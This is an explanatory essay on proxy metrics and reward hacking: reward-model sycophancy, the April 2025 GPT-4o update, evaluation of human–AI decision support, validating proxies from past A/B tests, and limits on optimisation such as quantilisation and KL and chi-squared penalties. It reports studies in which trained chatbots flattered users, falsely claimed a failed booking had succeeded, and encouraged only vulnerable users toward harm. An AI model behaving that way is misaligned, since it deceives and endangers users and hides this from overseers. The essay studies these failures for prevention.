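Optimising against the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. As Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among more answers, up to 32, the language model's feedback on people's arguments followed the user's opinion more closely. But the language model became less likely to change a factual answer to suit the user, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, it repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy existed before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

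A further test shows how much the choice of reward model can matter. Sharma and colleagues told a language model to be sycophantic, collected 4,096 answers for each misconception and used a reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge of truth would have picked an honest answer about 75% of the time. The Claude 2 reward model did so only about 25% of the time, so it often passed over an available honest answer. It did somewhat better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it was scoring.

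*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) found a clearer increase in sycophancy with an open reward model, UltraRM. Papadatos and Freedman asked a language model to comment on 300 poems and mentioned that the user liked or disliked each one. The more comments UltraRM had to choose from, the more closely the chosen comment matched the user's opinion. They then trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from UltraRM's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. With this correction, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy. GPT-4 compared the comments, so the improvement was not just a better score from their own classifier. But they tested choosing from at most 32 comments, and stronger optimisation might find sycophantic answers that the classifier misses.

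### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

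Adding a new signal with a modest weight can reverse which answer training rewards, even if the main signal is unchanged. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If thumbs-up gets 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall, by 0.83 to 0.76. The same happens at any thumbs-up weight above about 22%.

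Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job was to chat with the model and notice anything odd, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the new version despite the testers' concerns.

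By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

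The A/B test added less evidence than it seemed to because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal used to train the model in the update. If flattery raises the number of thumbs-up, a model trained on them will flatter more and get more approval in the test. The testers were a more independent check because they judged the conversations by other standards.

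OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs signal was to blame. OpenAI describes the explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

### Training directly on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more extreme version in simulation. Language models played users who talked to a chatbot and then approved or disapproved of its replies. Each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and then collected new conversations. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

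In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when told about it. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was giving such replies.

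The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. In a second experiment, even when only 2% of the users in the temptation setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still advising everyone else properly. The researchers made those users fairly easy to spot by hinting in their background descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may contain weaker clues.

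Such selective behaviour is hard to see in average ratings. If 2% of users are vulnerable and harmful replies raise their approval by 30 percentage points, overall approval rises by only 0.6 points, which looks like an ordinary small improvement. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored no worse than before.

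Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, which improved the chatbots' results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbots to manipulate users in subtler ways that the filter did not catch.

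## Evaluating decision support by trust, preference and prediction tasks

Users' approval can also mislead a team that never trains on it. Many systems, such as software that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject, only give advice. The outcome that matters is the quality of the decisions people make with the system's help. Measuring this requires a trial in which users do real work, so developers often use something easier to measure. They test how accurate the model is by itself, ask users whether they trust or prefer it, or set a *prediction task*, in which people guess what the model will decide.

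### When a less accurate model gives better decisions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyse a person who either accepts the model's advice or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving a case costs λ points of effort. Suppose the person solves cases correctly with probability a, and the model's stated confidence is accurate. The person should then accept the advice whenever the confidence is at least

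a − λ/(1 + β)

This threshold is 75% if the person always solves cases correctly, a mistake deducts 1 point and solving a case deducts half a point. The table applies the threshold to three invented models, each advising on 100 yes-or-no cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Cases the person accepts | Cases the person solves | Points without the person | Points with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 (model wrong in 4) | 20 (model wrong in 6) | 80 | 82 |
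| B | 88% | 80 (model wrong in 2) | 20 (model wrong in 10) | 76 | 86 |
| C | 88% | 84 (model wrong in 4) | 16 (model wrong in 8) | 76 | 84 |

Model B makes more errors than A, but it has low confidence in most of them, so the person catches those. Two wrong decisions get through with B, compared with four with A. Model C results in as many wrong decisions as A, but the person makes four fewer checks. A team choosing by accuracy would pick A, which gives this person the worst result.

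Bansal and colleagues then tried training classifiers for the joint payoff directly, on data about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Their training objective was the *expected* payoff, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If a model becomes 95% sure of a correct answer instead of 80%, the expected payoff for that case rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the person would accept the advice either way.

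This objective was also a poor proxy. Across four real datasets and two types of model, the expected payoff rose in six of eight comparisons, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell in all eight. On one credit dataset, the retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the person had to decide them all. The expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500, while the actual payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the real datasets found only tiny improvements in actual payoff. The argument against relying on accuracy is sound, but these experiments, which involved no people, give little indication of how much a real team could gain by acting on it.

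*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested 110 people, who watched short animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Their initial answers were right about 55% of the time. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer.

| AI's accuracy | Chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | Participants' final accuracy |
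|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

The least accurate AI led to decisions as good as any, because people could tell from its confidence score when to ignore it. However, a 99% separation between right and wrong answers would be hard to achieve in a real system. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how to use the confidence score, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Accuracy also matters more when the user knows less. In Li and Steyvers's model, someone who can only guess should always follow the AI, so its accuracy alone determines the result.

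The value of a model's advice also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses how errors shared by the human and the AI limit what a team can gain. If a doctor and a model misjudge the same 20 of 100 patients, choosing between their answers cannot correct any of those mistakes. When they have no mistakes in common, at least one of them is right about each patient.

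### Teams that use generative AI

The review mentioned in the first section, which found that human–AI teams did worse than the better partner alone, mostly covered older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review's studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect either way, which might have suggested that the problem was disappearing.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results varied widely between experiments, and the human checks of the agents' work were small.

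Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that people benefit from the AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. This matters most when the AI is stronger than the human. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the older review found that teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

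Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often tends to raise their score, so this finding doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors.

People can do poorly with a model that is accurate on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do next. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the people who didn't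 use them.

Much of the loss happened in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, and users often left it out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some information the model needed. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models.

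The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions and close part of the gap, but a higher exam score would not show that the gap had narrowed.

In some tasks, people make up for a weaker model. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared language models that look up documents before answering. The model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate on its own than the one with 8 billion, but people did about equally well with either, even though they rated the larger one as more reliable. A team that chose between them by standalone accuracy or users' ratings would have paid for the larger model without getting better answers.

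### The nutrition experiments

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a prediction task with the real decision it was meant to stand in for. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time.

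Participants saw two types of explanation from the AI, each for half of the photographs. The example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI had identified as similar. The rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. In one case, the similar plates showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

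In the prediction experiment, participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 183 after checking that they were paying attention. In the decision experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. The researchers kept 102 of 113 people, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's advice without explanations, and 65 saw it with both kinds of explanation.

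| Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Decision experiment** | | |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

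People preferred example-based explanations when predicting the AI's decisions and rule-based ones when making their own. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they made fewer mistakes with the example-based explanations. Prediction scores were the same for both kinds, so they did not reveal this difference.

Making the task realistic did not make people's preferences a better guide. Participants in the prediction experiment happened to prefer the explanations that helped people catch errors, but participants in the decision experiment preferred the other explanations. A team would have had to score the decisions to find out which explanations improved them.

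Even then, which kind of explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If the figures in the table are accurate, example-based explanations lead to more correct decisions only when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain, because the three-point difference on correct advice could easily be chance. If missing an error is especially harmful, example-based explanations may be worth using even when the AI is more accurate than that.

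The AI raised people's accuracy from 46% to 68% with advice alone and to 74% with explanations. But the AI by itself was right 75% of the time, so even the people who saw explanations did no better than if they had accepted all of its advice.

### Attention to the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues argue that the two tasks gave different results because one demanded more attention. Participants had to read the explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but someone making a real decision can skip it and follow the advice. Participants in the prediction experiment found the rule-based explanations more demanding, and people tend to avoid mental effort. In the decision experiment, they may have accepted the AI's answer to avoid working through the ingredients, while taking the detailed list as a sign of competence.

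A further study offers some support. The researchers asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, which also made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the example-based explanations, as in the prediction experiment. But most were graduate students rather than online workers, so the difference may have come from who took part. The two main experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether participants saw the true fat content. The researchers repeated both experiments almost unchanged and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably real, but its cause is less certain.

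### What trust ratings miss

A trust rating measures how much people trust a system, but good decisions require them to trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Each person saw a language model's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

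Explanations and sources both made people more confident and led them to rate the model's justification more highly. But explanations made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. A team that looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement from either feature, and could not have known that explanations also led people to accept more errors.

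People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A developer who removed such contradictions without correcting the answers might therefore get better ratings even though people made worse decisions.

### What prediction tasks measure

Researchers still use prediction tasks for language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, judges a model's explanations by how well they help predict the model's response to a changed input. People can succeed at such a task without understanding how the model works, although researchers often treat success as a sign of understanding.

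In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph the AI had used, and its overlap with the true region was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Although participants had no prior knowledge of the task, some predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which pattern it used.

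Participants predicted less accurately with 70% overlap than with 100%, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. Raising an explanation's correctness score from 55% to 70% might therefore not help users. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their prediction scores only when the highlighting was fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were faulty.

An explanation that describes a model correctly may still mislead its reader about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to adjust the readings. Many popular explanation methods will then mark age as important, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

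### Prediction tasks as an early screen

The case for prediction tasks is that developers may have dozens of possible explanations and can't run a realistic trial of each. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow research down. In their own work, they paid $2 for a seven-minute prediction session and $5 for a ten-minute decision session. The saving was modest because anyone can judge a plate of food. It would be much larger if the real task needed radiologists and the prediction task did not.

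A prediction task used as a screen only has to remove bad options. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, it would have shown that highlighting with 70% overlap or less was worse than fully correct highlighting. In the nutrition experiments, the prediction scores were equal, so a team using the screen would rightly have taken both kinds of explanation on to a realistic trial. The team would have made a mistake only if it had treated the tie as proof that the two were equally good, or had used preference to choose between them.

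Simulated users would be cheaper still. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used them to predict which explanations would suit each task before testing with real people. The simulated users only had to rank the explanations in the right order, not behave exactly like people.

Simulated users may not meet that standard, though it is reasonable. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people had. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. A team that had used those scores to choose scenarios for human testing might have left out the ones where people most needed help.

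## Testing a proxy and limiting its optimisation

Bean and colleagues could tell that their simulated patients were a poor stand-in because they had tested real people on the same scenarios. A team can check any proxy this way if it has recorded both the proxy and the outcome for past work. The best time to check is before anyone optimises the proxy, because if the proxy turns out to be poor, the team has lost only the time spent checking.

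### Write down how the proxy should work

The team starts by writing down the outcome, the proxy, and how raising the proxy should improve the outcome, step by step. A video service might write that better recommendations help people find programmes they like, so they watch more and keep their subscriptions. Autoplay also makes people watch more, but it doesn't help them find programmes they like, so this explanation gives no reason to expect that autoplay will make them more likely to keep their subscriptions.

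*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends this exercise along with "pre-gaming", imagining how someone could raise the metric without serving the goal. Rewarding class attendance, for example, may bring in students who then sleep or disrupt the lesson. Pre-gaming takes little time, but a training run will explore far more ways of raising the metric than people in a meeting can think of, so the team still needs data.

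### Compare past interventions

The most useful data come from past experiments that measured effects on both the proxy and the outcome. Comparing heavy users with light ones is not enough, because hidden causes such as free time can affect both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose the video service has run eight experiments that lasted long enough to measure retention.

| Change tested | Effect on weekly viewing (minutes) | Effect on retention (percentage points) | Same direction? |
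|---|---|---|---|
| New recommendations | +6 | +0.30 | Yes |
| Better search | +4 | +0.24 | Yes |
| Clearer categories | +3 | +0.12 | Yes |
| Faster loading | +2 | +0.06 | Yes |
| Shorter programme descriptions | −2 | −0.08 | Yes |
| No "continue watching" row | −4 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Autoplay | +8 | −0.16 | No |
| Daily reminder emails | +3 | −0.10 | No |

The effects have the same direction in six of the eight experiments, a sign-agreement rate of 75%. This is weak evidence by itself, since eight coin tosses would give six or more heads 14% of the time.

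The slope is how much retention changes for each extra minute of viewing. Multiplying the two effects in each row and adding the products gives 2.70. Dividing this by the sum of the squared viewing effects (158) gives a slope of 0.017 percentage points per minute. This calculation assumes that a change with no effect on viewing has no effect on retention.

That slope is a poor guide to any of the changes. In the six experiments that agree, it is 0.050, about three times as high, and in the other two, autoplay and reminder emails, it is negative. Both of these changes prompt people to watch without helping them find anything. The service could therefore use viewing time to judge changes to search and recommendations, but measure retention directly for changes that prompt people to watch. Explaining exceptions after seeing the results is risky, because people can usually find an explanation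 that fits. The case for treating autoplay separately is stronger than for the emails, because the written account had already cast doubt on autoplay.

The past experiments should also resemble the ones the team plans to run. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared launch rules on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to future ones. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result and has since computed it for 257 tests. Meta had similarly relied on earlier experiments when it reweighted its search objective. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds a check for groups of users in which an existing proxy fails.

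### Correct for shared noise

The effects in the table are estimates, and chance affects both columns because each experiment measures viewing and retention on the same users. If the group given the new version happens to include more enthusiasts, both numbers will be higher even if the change did nothing. Over many experiments, these chance differences make the proxy and the outcome appear to move together.

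*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, from Google and Google DeepMind, illustrates this with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome each have a variance of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.2. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 0.02, and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.7. The variances and covariances of the true effects and the noise add, so the estimated effects each have a variance of 0.03, and their covariance is 0.002 + 0.014 = 0.016. Their correlation is therefore 0.53, compared with a true correlation of 0.2. The paper describes this example as exaggerated, but many of the company's real metrics had a noise correlation of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

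A team can estimate the noise from the differences between users within each experiment, and subtract it:

(0.016 − 0.014) / (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.2

The paper does this with a statistical model that also allows for experiments of different sizes. Bibaut and colleagues instead split each experiment's users at random, for example into two halves. They measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so a surplus of enthusiasts in one half can't raise both estimates. Collecting more experiments of the same size only makes the wrong slope look more precise.

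Noise also affects which proxy a team should choose. The Google researchers define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the outcome's *true* effect:

quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A's true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome's, but its noise variance is 8 times the variance of those effects. Its quality is 0.9/3 = 0.30. Metric B's correlation is only 0.6, but its noise variance is 0.44 times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. With 16 times as many users, these ratios are 16 times smaller, and A's quality rises to 0.73 while B's rises to 0.59.

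The researchers used this formula to combine three metrics, with weights that depended on each experiment's size. They evaluated the combination on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, scoring it only on tests they had not used to set the weights. The combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. In the paper's statistical model, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the true long-term effect only about 60% of the time. That figure includes experiments with almost no effect, so a team that acts only on clear results will be right more often.

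A metric can be sensitive without being good. One of the three metrics gave a statistically significant result in 37% of the tests, twice as often as the combination. But on a score that rewards agreement with the long-term result and penalises contradiction, it got 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the combination.

### A two-week proxy at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether Netflix would have made the same decisions using a proxy as using the outcome it stood in for. Their data covered 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, and the proxy was a prediction of that average from the measure's first 14 days.

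They report that the proxy and the 63-day outcome gave the same verdict (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no clear difference" would have matched 79% of the 63-day results. The 95% also looks slightly too high. The proxy found no clear difference in 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the outcome did, so agreement can't have exceeded about 92.5%.

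Two other figures are more useful for a launch decision. Of the versions that would have launched based on the proxy, 79% were clearly better at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions that were clearly better at 63 days, and none that were clearly worse.

Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable if the team can test more ideas. If Netflix detected only 65% of good changes, it would need to run about 54% more tests to find the same number of improvements. Shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones and require few resources to test.

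The comparison somewhat overstates the proxy's reliability. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, and both come from the same users, so some of the agreement is shared noise. Both tests would also miss a change that tires people only after six months.

Measuring the outcome over a shorter period will not suit every product. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists several exceptions. A test that lasts less than a month can't show whether someone is active every month, and few people book a trip in any given fortnight. Short-run revenue may mislead where raising it reduces engagement, and past patterns may not hold for a new product or a radical redesign.

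### Set the limits in advance

Before optimising, the team should decide how large a gain must be to count. It can base this on how much scores vary between identical versions of the system, as Meta did with its variance probes. If the team tests 20 changes that have no effect and accepts any that score more than 1.64 standard deviations above the baseline, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard deviations reduces that chance to about 5%.

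If the outcome is available but noisy, the team can also decide in advance how much weight to give it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives a formula that shifts weight from the proxy to the outcome as the experiment grows. In the paper's main simulation settings, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, and the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight with 1,000 users in each group and 11% with 20,000. Effects on the proxy are about ten times as large as effects on the outcome in these settings, so the proxy has more than half of the influence even at a weight of 11%.

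A stricter launch threshold makes the formula favour the proxy more, because a noisy outcome rarely clears a high threshold, while a precise proxy does so more often. A team that raises its threshold should therefore also check the outcome separately.

The last decision is how much to optimise, for example how many candidates or training steps to allow. A reasonable limit is the largest change in the proxy that past experiments produced. In the invented table, no change raised viewing by more than eight minutes a week, so the service has no evidence about what happens to retention if viewing rises by thirty minutes.

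### Keep a sample of real outcomes

While optimising the proxy, the team needs a sample of real outcomes that it does not optimise. Stopping a run when the score on this sample falls is a light form of optimisation, so the final estimate should come from a second sample.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how a team might watch for divergence. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. It had mostly stopped giving an answer in the required form, probably in large part because its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before the final line.

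They tracked the correlation between the reward and answer correctness over the latest 128 outputs, expecting a value close to 1 for a healthy reward. The correlation hovered around zero and ended at −0.02, which correctly showed that the reward was unrelated to correctness. But because it stayed near zero, it couldn't show when the answers started to get worse.

Their average score for correctness also hid the collapse, barely moving while the number of useful answers fell by six-sevenths. The score was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04.

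Sahoo and Shenk knew the right answer to every question, which is rare outside a benchmark. A team that could check only one output in 100 would need 12,800 outputs to fill a window of 128 checked ones, and their training run produced only about 15,000. A shorter window would make the correlation too noisy to use. With 20 checked outputs, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.44 when the true correlation is zero.

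When few outcomes have been checked, their average is a better guide than their correlation with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk also tested early versions of the model on 84 held-out questions. Accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, so a small fixed test showed the decline within the first tenth of training. Twenty questions would have been enough to detect the final collapse, because the model would have answered about ten correctly before training and one or two after.

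A monitor also needs to be independent of the reward. One of the paper's other diagnostics scored how lawyerly the text looked, using the same three features as the reward. Its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, by which point almost every answer, right or wrong, scored close to the maximum. Reading a few outputs can catch faults that no score covers, as it did for the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off.

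### Early stopping

Early stopping ends optimisation when real outcomes stop improving or when training reaches a preset limit. It works well if the outcome rises before it falls and the team can measure it quickly. If the outcome takes six months to measure, training will have finished before the team can tell when it peaked.

Early stopping also cannot help when optimising the proxy does harm from the start. None of the three early versions of the legal model was more accurate than the untrained one, so the best choice was not to train on the proxy.

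### Choosing at random among good options

A team can pick at random from, say, the top 1% of options by proxy score instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed this method in 2016 under the name *quantilisation*. Suppose that one of 10,000 options would be disastrous but has the highest score. Picking at random from the top 100 selects it 1% of the time, instead of every time.

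Picking at random from the top 1% gives protection because it can make any option at most 100 times as likely as it was under ordinary sampling, so a very rare disaster remains fairly rare. It also gives up some of the gain. With normal, independent errors and a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the outcome, picking the option with the highest proxy score out of 10,000 improves the outcome by about 3.5 standard deviations, while picking at random from the top 1% improves it by about 2.4.

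The method fails if the fault is common to begin with. If 5% of a model's answers flatter the user and all of them score in the top 10%, half of the answers selected from that top 10% will be flattery. The method also weakens over a long series of choices, because picking from the top half ten times in a row can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as it would be without selection.

The team must also avoid being too selective. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, extreme selection does no better than no selection. They point out that the theorem also covers a system that picks at random among acceptable options.

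### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained one with probability P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence from the original model is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero if these probabilities have not changed. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The idea is that the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from.

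Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward's error has a heavy tail. The trained model can behave exactly like the original almost all the time but very rarely give an answer with an enormous reward. For example, the original model might give an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the trained model with probability 10/t.

| Reward of the rare answers | How often the trained model gives them | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
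|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 15 | 0.002 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in a million | About 15 | 0.00003 |

The rise in average reward stays the same while the penalty almost disappears. By making the rare answers more extreme, the model could reach any average reward with almost no penalty. If the true quality of answers has a light tail, the enormous rewards consist almost entirely of error, and average quality barely changes.

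The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think that training would more often move further from the original model. Even using the best text from their search for extreme scores in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They also prove that weakening the penalty improves the outcome without limit if the error is independent of the outcome, both have light tails, and the outcome has no upper limit.

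Capping the reward prevents the failure in the table but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose capped reward is the same for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

A proxy can also be badly wrong about ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that training can exploit such an error while staying close to the original model, by making an existing fault more common. The legal model was trained with a KL penalty, and its accuracy fell by a third while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. The penalty's weight was small, though, and a larger one might have slowed the fall.

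### A penalty with a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty. It considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the ordinary behaviour achieves. In one of the paper's simulations, average speed is the proxy for short journeys. The optimised cars block the motorway entrances, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

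Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, the average of P(x)/Q(x) − 1 over the new behaviour. Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm penalises behaviour that used to be very rare much more heavily. In the table above, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and larger in the others, so this penalty would block that trick.

They prove that, with both gains in standard deviations and a correlation of r under the ordinary behaviour,

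true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

This holds whatever the shape of the error, so a team can also use it to decide how selective quantilisation should be. Picking at random from the top fraction α gives χ² = 1/α − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9, the guaranteed gains are:

| Picked at random from | Guaranteed gain in the outcome (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
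| Top 50% | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | None |

The real gain will usually be larger. If the errors are normally distributed, picking from the top 20% would give a gain of 1.26. But a team that knows only the correlation has no guarantee once it picks from the top 1%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty measures. A KL penalty usually compares the actions the old and new systems would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the old one by that measure, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often each system reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

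They tested the penalties in five settings. Higher numbers are better, and each column has its own scale.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Toy gardening task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

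Optimising the proxy with no penalty gave much worse results than ordinary behaviour in every setting. The usual KL penalty prevented that but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between runs.

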